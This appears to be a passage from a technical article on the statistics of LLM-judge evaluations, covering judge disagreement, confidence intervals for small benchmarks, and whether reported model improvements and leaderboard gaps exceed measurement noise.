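These calculations count only the judge's calls. If the answers take a lot of time or compute to produce, as in long programming tasks, it makes sense to have more judges score each one. If they take little, it is better to divide the answers among the judges. Zhu and colleagues propose a round robin, in which the judges take turns and each answer gets one score. With Anand's MT-Bench variances, the threshold would be 0.31 points if four judges each scored a different 30 of 120 items, and 0.39 if all four scored the same 30, which takes the same number of calls. The same judge must score both systems on any given item, since otherwise differences in leniency between judges don't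 cancel.

Zhu and colleagues tested the round robin by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their scores. With five judge calls per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of the samples, compared with 20% for the round robin. With 50 calls per question, the round robin's top model almost always matched the panel's, but a single judge's still differed about half the time. This test favors the round robin because it uses the same five judges as the panel, whose top model is treated as the right answer.

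### Do other experiments find the same limit?

The average scores in Zhu and colleagues' *CyclicJudge* imply a single-judge limit of about 0.57 for MT-Bench, or 0.77 without their weakest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B. Anand's limits were 0.600 with all nine judges and 0.798 with the six current ones. The agreement is encouraging, but the *CyclicJudge* estimate is rough. It comes from only five systems, all of which were also judges, so self-preference may have increased the disagreement among the judges.

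On MindEval, a test in which models provide mental health support to simulated patients, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.74. Yet four of the five judges ranked the systems in the same order. They disagreed about the size of the gaps, because some used much more of the scale. Gemini 3 Flash's average scores for the five systems ran from 1.69 to 4.72, while Llama 3.3 70B's ran from 3.38 to 4.67. Judge-by-system variance includes such differences in compression, so a low limit doesn't always mean another judge would reverse the order.

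Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem in estimates of a single average. On 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges' overall average scores accounted for 43.8% of the error variance. Much of this error would cancel in a comparison of two systems, and Messing's model has no judge-by-system term, so the result is not evidence for or against Anand's limit.

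Messing also simulated an analyst who uses one judge and one prompt and ignores the uncertainty from that choice. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts on matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The analyst's 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, although they covered it reasonably well with 100. More matches narrowed the intervals around the chosen judge's average, which differed from the target. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the error variance, so adding items was the best first step.

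### Repeats, copies and shared errors

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly can make it look more reliable than it is. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges and also ran a single judge ten times. For a given answer, the standard deviation of scores was two to four times as large between judges as between runs of one judge. Some of that gap is due to differences in leniency, but Sunkavalli separated leniency from disagreement about particular essays and found that the disagreement alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for differences between repeats.

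*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated scores. The scores from one model with one prompt agreed across runs at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But their reliability was 0.74 when other models and other wordings of the prompt counted as equally acceptable. Using five runs raised the reliability to 0.78, while using one run of each of three models raised it to 0.87.

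Technical faults can make repeats even more misleading. Anand's first results showed no repeat noise because the service that passed requests to the judges had saved earlier replies and returned them again. The repeated judgments were identical to the last character in 99.8% of cases. Anand discovered the fault from the identifiers attached to each reply. Anyone who measures a judge's consistency through such a service without checking for saved replies may wrongly conclude that the judge is perfectly consistent.

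Running one model through several providers isn't much better. In Anand's study, the variance between a judge and its duplicate in their preferences for particular systems was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the variance between distinct current models, so the disagreement comes mainly from the models and not from where they run. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that the choice of judge model caused more variation than the prompt or the rating scale.

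Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they provide as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. On the first of three datasets, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth 2.9 to 3.5 independent ones on three sets of preference data.

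A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and did worse than the best judge on the other two datasets. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that a majority of five judges did not beat the best one. But a team without human labels won't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible precaution against picking a bad one.

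Anand's results seem to contradict Kohli's because the two studies measure different errors. Anand measured how far each judge's preferences depart from the average judge's, while Kohli measured how often judges depart from the human answer. When Anand averaged groups of two or three judges, the judge-by-system variance fell to between 0.93 and 1.11 times the value predicted for independent judges. But if every judge overrates the same system, Anand's calculation includes that error in the system variance, which it treats as signal. Adding judges brings the result closer to the average judge's opinion, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

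### What the limit depends on

The limit depends on what counts as a system as well as on the choice of judges. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between Anand's systems came from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. If the aim is to distinguish models rather than configurations, the limit with nine judges falls from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. The limit also falls when all the systems are close in quality, and it changes with the rubric. In one of Anand's experiments, having judges choose between two answers nearly removed the limit.

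How widely the conclusion is meant to apply also matters. Kishore distinguishes between judges that stand for any capable model and judges that are themselves the intended instrument. In the second case, their preferences for particular answers are part of what the evaluation measures rather than error. Treating the judges as the intended instrument raised the reliability of a three-model panel from 0.93 to 0.98 in Kishore's simulated example. A developer who only wants to know which system Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefers can similarly ignore the single-judge limit, but can't claim that the preferred system is better in general.

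Reliability and a threshold expressed in standard deviations both depend on which systems are in the study. The threshold in points doesn't, and it is easier to estimate. Anand's uncertainty about it was about 7% either way, compared with more than 100% for the system variance, which was estimated from only 42 systems.

Statistics that need only one judge and no human labels have a more serious version of the problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten points. KR-20, a common statistic, measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the low value is not evidence that the judge was poor.

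In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A study with a single judge and prompt can't separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers, because it has no variation between judges to measure. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a point. Haiku was clearly lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present, but KR-20 did not reveal this.

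### Reliable judges can still be wrong

A single human rater also has a limit, which can be lower than an LLM judge's. Anand compared the two on SummEval, where three experts and five crowd workers rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. The variance from raters favouring particular systems was 0.07 to 0.13 times the system variance for the LLM judges, 0.34 times for the experts and 0.67 times for the crowd workers. These ratios imply limits of 0.88 to 0.93 for one LLM judge, 0.75 for one expert and 0.60 for one crowd worker.

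This is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLM judges do, because severity cancels out when the same raters score both systems. Anand cautions that the comparison probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are, because SummEval covers an old summarisation task and only one aspect of quality was used. LLM judges may also agree with each other more because they share errors.

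In the same collection, making the judges more reliable did not make them much more accurate. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stayed flat across the last four combinations of judges and articles that Anand tried. The judges identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 18.8% by chance, and adding judges or articles did not improve this.

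In Kishore's simulation, the models rewarded longer answers more than the simulated human raters did, but these checks missed the bias. The models' combined scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human averages, and their mean was almost the same as the humans'. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the models' and humans' scores with the length of each answer. For every standard deviation of extra length, about 10 words, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores.

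## Which confidence intervals can be trusted with few items?

The 95% intervals in the previous sections extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a roughly bell-shaped curve even if the scores themselves do not. They also require the scores in the sample to vary about as much as scores across the whole pool of possible items. Both conditions can fail when an evaluation has a few dozen items and most of the scores are the same.

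Statisticians check a type of confidence interval by measuring its coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. They simulate thousands of evaluations in which they know the true value and calculate an interval from each. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If the coverage is only 80%, the intervals are too narrow, and 20% of them miss the true value, four times as many as a developer would expect.

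### How the bootstrap works

A bootstrap interval comes from resampling the data instead of from a formula. Suppose two systems answer the same 30 items. The analyst calculates the difference between their scores on each item. A computer draws 30 values at random from these differences, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some differences appear several times and others not at all. It records the mean of this resample and repeats the process, often 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these means.

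In the five-item example in the first section, the differences were 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. One resample might be 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. About a third of resamples leave out the zero and have a mean of 1. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0.

If the items come in groups, the bootstrap has to draw whole groups. For a safety test with 40 scenarios and five rewordings of each, it should draw 40 scenarios and take all five differences from each one. Drawing the 200 items separately would make the interval too narrow because, as Miller notes, the bootstrap depends on independent draws just as the ordinary formula does.

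### Why compressed scores are a hard case

Suppose a judge that compresses the scale gives both systems an 8 on 29 of 30 items. On the last item, it gives the first system an 8 and the second a 9. The mean difference is 1/30, or about 0.033 points.

A resample leaves out the one informative item with probability (29/30)³⁰, or 36%, and every difference in it is then zero. Another 37% of resamples include the item once, 19% twice and 6% three times. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 0 to 0.10.

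This is too narrow. For example, if the second system scores one point higher on 5% of the items in the pool and ties on the rest, the true difference is 0.05. About 21% of 30-item samples will contain none of those items. All 30 differences are then zero, so every resample has a mean of zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. The ordinary interval does the same in these samples. Both intervals contain the true difference in about 78% of all samples.

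Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because resampling can't produce a kind of item the sample lacks. A judge that used more of the scale might have given the two systems slightly different scores on many items, and the spread of those differences would have shown how uncertain their mean is.

### Better intervals for pass/fail scores

Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail on real benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some of the ordinary intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

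If a model passes all 20 questions, the ordinary formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. It uses the observed pass rate to estimate the standard error, and a pass rate of 100% implies no variation. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering every possible true pass rate and keeping those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate under consideration. For an observed pass rate p on n items, with z = 1.96, its ends are

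(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which pass rates are plausible before seeing any data, and theirs treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 20 passes out of 20, the interval, which is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, runs from 84% to 99.9%. To compare two models, the analyst draws thousands of pass rates from each model's updated distribution and subtracts one set from the other. The share of draws in which the first model has the higher rate is the probability that it is better, which an ordinary confidence interval can't provide.

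In their main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates at random and simulated 200 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each. The ordinary and bootstrap intervals were too narrow, especially in the smaller evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

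When the questions came in groups, clustered standard errors were also too small in the smaller evaluations. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage throughout.

These simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because they draw the true pass rates from the same distribution that the prior assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, such as one in which most models do well, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the ordinary ones. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from the match between the prior and the simulated pass rates.

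### Coverage with 15 to 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which Arawjo published with the software package evalstats, covers rating scales, which many LLM judges use and which Bowyer and colleagues did not test. The simulated data included pass rates from 2% to 98%, scores anywhere between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, some of them clustered near the top or bottom of the scale. For comparisons of two systems, Arawjo also varied the true difference and the correlation between the systems' scores. The real data were small random samples from large benchmarks, with the average over the full benchmark as the true value.

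The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the difference between two systems tested on the same items. The last column gives the lowest coverage in any simulated scenario.

| Scores | Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, simulated | Bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 1% |
| Pass/fail, simulated | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 92% |
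| Pass/fail, real | Bootstrap | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% | – |
| Pass/fail, real | Bonett–Price | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% | – |
| Ratings 1–5, simulated | Bootstrap | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% | 70% |
| Ratings 1–5, simulated | t interval | 94.2% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 74% |
| Ratings 1–5, simulated | Bayesian | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 87% |
| Continuous, simulated | Bootstrap | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 82% |
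| Continuous, simulated | Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 87% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The evidence against them is strongest for pass/fail scores, although they did worse on simulated data than on real data. The simulations deliberately included very lopsided comparisons, and in the worst of them only 1% of the bootstrap intervals contained the true difference. On real pass/fail data, the bootstrap's average coverage was about 95% by 80 items.

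For ratings, the bootstrap's average coverage was only about 2 percentage points too low with 30 items. The worst case, 70%, is more concerning and probably occurred where the scores bunched together most. Arawjo had no real rating data to check this, because large benchmarks that use rating scales are hard to find. Some of the smaller shortfalls in the last column are due to chance, since with 300 simulated evaluations per scenario, even a perfect 95% interval would occasionally show coverage of around 91%.

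More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not solve the problem. BCa, which adjusts for bias and skewness, did even worse than the basic version on simulated pass/fail data, with 55% coverage for 15 items. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the resampled values, averaged 95% coverage for ratings and continuous scores. But its intervals became slightly too wide as the number of items grew, and its worst-case coverage for ratings was still 70%.

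### The recommended intervals

Arawjo recommends a different interval for each kind of score.

| Scores | One system's average | Difference between two systems on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
| Ratings | Logit-t | Bayesian normal-inverse-gamma |
| Continuous, with fixed ends | Logit-t | Logit-t |

The Bonett–Price interval adds two imaginary items to the data, one that only the first system passes and one that only the second passes. If the second system alone passes b of n items and the first alone passes c, let p = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval for the second system's lead is

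(p − q) ± 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²)/(n + 2))

If two systems get the same result on all 30 items, the ordinary interval has zero width, but this one runs from −8.7 to 8.7 percentage points. If the second system passes one item that the first fails and they agree on the other 29, it runs from −7.4 to 13.7 points, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a substantial lead for the second system.

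In small samples, a t interval replaces the ordinary interval's multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, such as 2.05 for 30 items. The logit-t interval does this calculation on the logit scale and converts the result back, so it can't extend past the ends of the scoring scale. The Bayesian interval for ratings starts with a weak assumption about the average difference and how much the differences vary, which keeps the estimated variation above zero even if every rating is the same.

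The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo based this cutoff loosely on the simulations, in which limiting false positives without losing power became hardest at 15 items.

With few items, even intervals with good coverage can be too wide to be informative. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 customer support tickets using eight different prompts, treated the results on all 120 as the truth, and then drew random samples of 20 tickets. The highest-scoring prompt in a sample was suboptimal 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time, or 82% with the BCa version. The Bonett–Price intervals, widened to allow for all 28 comparisons, almost always contained the true differences, but they ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the samples. With samples of 80 tickets, they ruled it out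 in 97%. That figure may be optimistic, because 80 is two thirds of the full set, so the samples may have varied less than fresh tickets would.

### When is the ordinary formula good enough?

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when there are many questions, unless the statistic or the sampling method is complicated. With thousands of questions, the ordinary formula gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap and is simpler. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works at that size, but they object to using it on the small, specialised benchmarks that have become common for testing advanced models.

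They also found a problem with Miller's exception for complicated statistics. Analysts often bootstrap the F1 score, for instance, because it combines two kinds of error and is not a simple average. In small samples, these bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a number of items above which the ordinary formula is safe, because that number depends on the data. If a model passes 142 of 164 items, the ordinary interval is 81.4% to 91.8% and the Wilson interval is 80.5% to 91.0%, so the choice hardly matters. But if a model fails a safety test on 1% of items, 300 items are too few for the ordinary formula. About 5% of samples will contain no failures and another 15% only one, and in both cases the ordinary interval ends below the true failure rate. It therefore contains the true rate in about 80% of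 samples, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval.

For a pass/fail test, the number of failures is therefore more useful than the number of items. For a comparison of two systems, the useful count is the number of items on which their results differ. For ratings, based on Arawjo's figures, a t interval on the item-by-item differences seems adequate from about 30 items if the differences vary. If nearly all of them are zero, a count of the items each system won is more informative than any interval for the mean.

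### Why overlapping intervals don't show that systems are equal

Two systems' scores can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. In Miller's invented example, Galleon scores 65.5% on the mathematics test and Dreadnought 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals, about 64.1% to 66.9% and 61.6% to 64.4%, overlap, but Galleon's lead is significant in the paired analysis described in the first section.

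If both systems have a standard error of s, their intervals stop overlapping only when the means are 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.92s, apart. The correct threshold uses the standard error of the difference, which Miller gives as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the systems' scores. For separate samples r is 0, and a difference of 2.77s is significant. For shared items with a correlation of 0.5, 1.96s is enough, half of what the overlap check demands.

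Suppose two systems are scored from 1 to 10 on the same 200 items, with a standard deviation of 1.7 for each system and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. Their confidence intervals separate only when the means differ by 0.47 points, while the paired test reaches significance at a difference of 0.24. To detect the same true difference with 80% power, the overlap check would need about 2.9 times as many items as the paired test.

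Checking whether 95% intervals overlap can miss a significant difference, but it won't flag one that isn't significant. The standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors, so if the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. This doesn't hold for charts whose error bars show one standard error. Those bars stop overlapping at a difference of 2s, which isn't significant if the samples are independent.

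If a developer publishes only the two models' means and standard errors, a reader can calculate a confidence interval for the difference by assuming that the models' scores are uncorrelated (r = 0). This interval will usually be too wide, because two models' scores on the same items tend to be positively correlated.

### Intervals that allow for the choice of judge

All of these intervals estimate how the result might vary with different items but the same judge. Anand compared bootstrap intervals from resampling items alone with the full significance threshold for one judge, which also accounts for judges' preferences for particular systems. Across the four item sets, the bootstrap intervals extended 0.34 to 0.49 points either side of the difference, while the full thresholds were 0.58 to 1.24 points. Resampling items alone understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. The nine-judge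 panel behind these figures includes a deliberately weak judge, so the factor would probably be smaller for a judge drawn from the six current models.

An analyst with several judges can resample them too. In each round, the computer draws a set of judges and a set of items, both with replacement, and averages the chosen judges' scores on the chosen items. It must use the same draw for both systems so that differences in the judges' leniency still cancel.

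Resampling judges works poorly when there are few of them. In the *CyclicJudge* experiment, GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Flash was 0.47, −0.17 or −0.19 points, depending on the judge. Resampling these three results gives 27 equally likely draws. One draw contains 0.47 three times and another contains −0.19 three times. Each has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval is the full range, −0.19 to 0.47. A t interval from the same results runs from about −0.90 to 0.97. With three judges, resampling understates the variance of their average by a third on average, and it doesn't widen the interval to allow for the small sample, as the t interval does with its larger multiplier. With one judge, every resample is identical, so resampling can't measure how much judges differ.

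Another option is to model the whole scoring process statistically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* proposes Bayesian generalised linear models, which add up several influences on a hidden scale and then convert the total into a rating, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. The influences can include properties of the grader, such as whether it is a human or an LLM, and of the answer, such as its length or which model wrote it. The analyst can then estimate the difference between two systems and the judges' biases from the same data, with an uncertainty range for each. The framework can also add uncertainty ranges to the usual measures of agreement between graders.

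A hierarchical version of the model also estimates how much judges typically differ and uses this to shrink extreme estimates. For example, if one judge seems to favour a system by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.3, but judges' preferences for particular systems usually have a standard deviation of about 0.17, as on Anand's MT-Bench items, the model would estimate this judge's preference at only about 0.10 points, because most of the apparent 0.4 is probably noise. The interval for the difference between systems also includes the uncertainty about such preferences, which resampling items alone leaves out.

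With only two or three judges, the data give little information about how much judges differ in general, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior. The analyst should try several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changes. The data should also include human scores for enough of the same answers, because LLM judges' scores alone can't show whether a longer answer deserves its higher score.

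## Are reported differences between leading models larger than the noise?

By 2024, MT-Bench scores had bunched so closely that the benchmark could no longer separate most leading models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a replacement called Arena-Hard and a measure of the problem called "separability with confidence", the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Across the 190 pairs formed by 20 models, MT-Bench separated 22.6% and Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. MT-Bench's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with human preferences, because a rank correlation does not account for uncertainty in the scores.

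Arena-Hard differed from MT-Bench in several ways at once. It had 500 prompts instead of 80 two-part questions. A language model chose those prompts for difficulty from 200,000 that people had entered in Chatbot Arena. The judge also compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 instead of scoring it alone. A second experiment tested the effect of prompt choice alone. With 250 prompts from another collection of real conversations, difficult prompts separated 86.7% of the model pairs, while randomly chosen ones separated 75.6%.

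High separability doesn't show that a ranking is right. When Li and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus, Arena-Hard still separated 83.7% of model pairs, but its agreement with confident human rankings fell from 90.9% to 66.7%. A judge that consistently rewards length will separate models by how much they write. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, and the advantage disappeared after a statistical correction for style.

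The 20 models also ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B. Telling models apart is harder when they are closer in quality, as the best ones usually are.

### How large are published improvements?

To compare published claims with the noise, Anand drew a random sample from 628 papers published from 2024 to 2026 and found 227 that used an LLM judge to compare systems. These papers yielded 157 usable improvements, one per paper. Sixty were on pointwise scales that Anand could convert to a range of 0 to 5, and 53 were win rates, the share of items on which the judge prefers a system's answer to a competitor's. Anand set aside the other 44 because their scales could not be converted.

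The table compares the improvements with Anand's significance thresholds for one judge at each benchmark's usual number of items. The 60 pointwise claims include the 17 MT-Bench claims.

| Claims | Number | Median improvement | Threshold | Share below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench scores | 17 | 0.17 points | 0.54 points | 100% |
| All pointwise scores | 60 | 0.28 points | 0.41 to 0.61 points | 60% to 73% |
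| Win rates | 53 | 7.0 percentage points | 9.8 to 10.1 percentage points | 70% |

Only the MT-Bench row compares claimed improvements with a threshold measured on the same questions. On MT-Bench's own scale from 1 to 10, the median claimed improvement is about 0.3 points and the threshold is about 1.0.

That threshold is demanding because the improvement must hold up with a different judge, drawn from a panel that included a deliberately weak one. If only the same judge's scores on new items matter, Anand's variances give a threshold of about 0.25 points for 80 items. The median claimed improvement is still smaller than that, so at least nine of the 17 would fall short. The threshold also assumes that the two systems are unrelated, so a smaller difference could be significant if a paper compares a model with a retrained version of itself.

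For the 60 pointwise claims as a group, Anand treats the 60% to 73% as an upper bound. Most come from tests built for a single paper, whose thresholds nobody has measured, so Anand used thresholds from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard instead. Those thresholds are probably too high, because Anand scored the items with a generic rubric, and MT-Bench separated systems better with its own scoring instructions. The bound isn't strict, because a test with few items and a poor judge could be noisier than the benchmarks Anand measured.

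The result for win rates is fragile because it rests on a small experiment, in which four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 items. Most of the threshold comes from the variance in judges' preferences for particular systems, which Anand estimated at 0.0011. Using only the comparisons that showed the system's answer first, Anand estimated 0.00034, which would lower the threshold at 500 items from 10.1 points to about 6.6, just below the median claim. With two judges instead of one, the share of claims below the threshold falls from 70% to 51%. However, these thresholds assume that the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. In a fixed order, the advantage of coming first averaged 8.6 points, more than the median claim.

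An improvement below the threshold may still be real. All 17 MT-Bench papers report a gain, but that is not evidence that the gains are real, because authors rarely present a loss as their main result.

### What do papers disclose?

Readers often can't check a claim themselves. Anand had a language model record what each of the 227 papers disclosed.

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91% |
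| States the number of items | 70% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 46% |
| Specifies the judge's version | 39% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Controls the order of the answers | 16% |

A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely about repetition, which the person found in 17% of the papers and the model in 20%. They agreed less about versions, which the person found in 73% and the model in 53%, so the 39% in the table may be too low. Anand also gives a range of 46% to 67% for the share of papers that report uncertainty.

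Only 64% of the papers state both the judge and the number of items, which Anand considers the minimum for estimating a threshold. Of the 60 pointwise improvements, 14 of the 35 from papers that state both exceeded the MT-Bench threshold, compared with 6 of the other 25. Anand infers that better-documented claims are more reliable, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is within the noise.

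### Why are the best models so hard to put in order?

Anand repeated the analysis with only ten frontier models, each in three prompt configurations. The table shows how much of the total variance in scores came from differences between systems.

| Item set | All systems | Frontier models only |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by Anand | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

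The screened items lost most of their power to separate systems, perhaps because items that separate weak models from strong ones are too easy to reveal differences among the strong ones. Arena-Hard lost much less of that power, but its figures are the least certain because Anand used only 17 of its prompts.

Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by an average of only 0.010 to 0.013 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand estimates that an evaluation with one judge would misorder such a pair 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Using three judges barely lowers this error rate.

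A true gap of 0.012 points is hard to detect mainly because it is so small, not because of the judge. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench items, the standard error of a difference is about 0.32 points, so the gap hardly affects which system comes out ahead. Even if the judge made no random errors and had no preferences for particular systems, each system would still do better on some items than on others. Anand's figures for that variation give a standard error of about 0.14 points, so this perfect judge would get the order wrong 47% of the time. It would need about 31,000 items to detect the gap with 80% power.

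A gap of 0.012 points is also too small for any user to notice. A wrong ranking therefore does little harm to someone choosing between two such models, who can decide on price or speed instead. It matters more when a developer uses it to claim that its model is the best in the world.

### A worked comparison from November 2026

Some current leaderboards publish confidence intervals, so readers can check whether the gaps between models exceed the noise. One is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which gives models professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts 220 tasks once. One judge from a panel of three leading LLMs then compares two models' files for the same task without being told which models made them.

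The results become Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Equal ratings mean 50%, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. At the end of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 ± 26. The table shows its lead over the next six entries. "Max" and "Xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Entry | Rating | Lead of Opus 5.5 (Max) | 95% interval for the lead |
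|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 1857 ± 25 | 9 | −27 to 45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 | 10 | −27 to 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1838 ± 23 | 28 | −7 to 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh) | 1836 ± 22 | 30 | −4 to 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1830 ± 27 | 36 | −1 to 73 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 ± 24 | 57 | 22 to 92 |

The last column assumes that the published intervals are 95% intervals and that the errors in different models' ratings are independent. For Muse Wonder Full, the margin is √(26² + 25²), or about 36 points, so its true rating could be from 27 points above Opus 5.5's to 45 below. Opus 5.5 would then win between 46% and 56% of direct comparisons, so the data don't show which model is better.

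They don't show that the two models are equal either. The minimum detectable effect for this pair is about 52 points, or a 57% win rate. If the true lead is 9 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 7,200 tasks.

Opus 5.5 has a significant lead over only one other entry in the table, Qwen4 Max. Even that lead would not be significant after correcting for all 105 pairs among the top 15 leaderboard entries, which would require a lead of about 63 points.

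The intervals could be too wide or too narrow for comparing two models. All the models attempt the same tasks, so some of the errors in two ratings may cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which would make the intervals too wide. But each model attempts a task only once, and the judges compare the resulting files with those of many opponents, so a lucky attempt improves the model's record against all of them. If the calculation treats those comparisons as independent, the intervals are too narrow. A different panel of judges might also prefer different models.

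Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 96 points lower at Xhigh than at Max, a bigger gap than the one between first and seventh place. Patel and colleagues found the same on Meta's GIM benchmark, where several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 logits between their lowest and highest reasoning settings. Their 47 configurations covered about 3 logits, so neighbouring configurations were about 0.065 apart on average. With intervals of about ±0.05 for each configuration, a difference needs to be about 0.07 to be significant. The highest setting of GPT-5.4 Pro beat the next one down by only 0.012, which is below that threshold.

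On a second leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the gaps are closer to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811, and Opus 5.5 follows with 1796. Their intervals overlap, but the 15-point lead just exceeds the margin of about 14. The lead is therefore significant when this pair is tested alone, but not after correcting for the three comparisons among the top three models.

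These intervals are less than half as wide as those on GDPval-AA, although AA-Briefcase has only 91 tasks. One likely reason is that AA-Briefcase grades each piece of work in several ways, with a checklist and separate comparisons of analysis and presentation. The grades for one piece of work are not independent, and the 91 tasks come from only four simulated projects. If the calculation ignores this grouping, the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, and a 15-point difference may be well within it.

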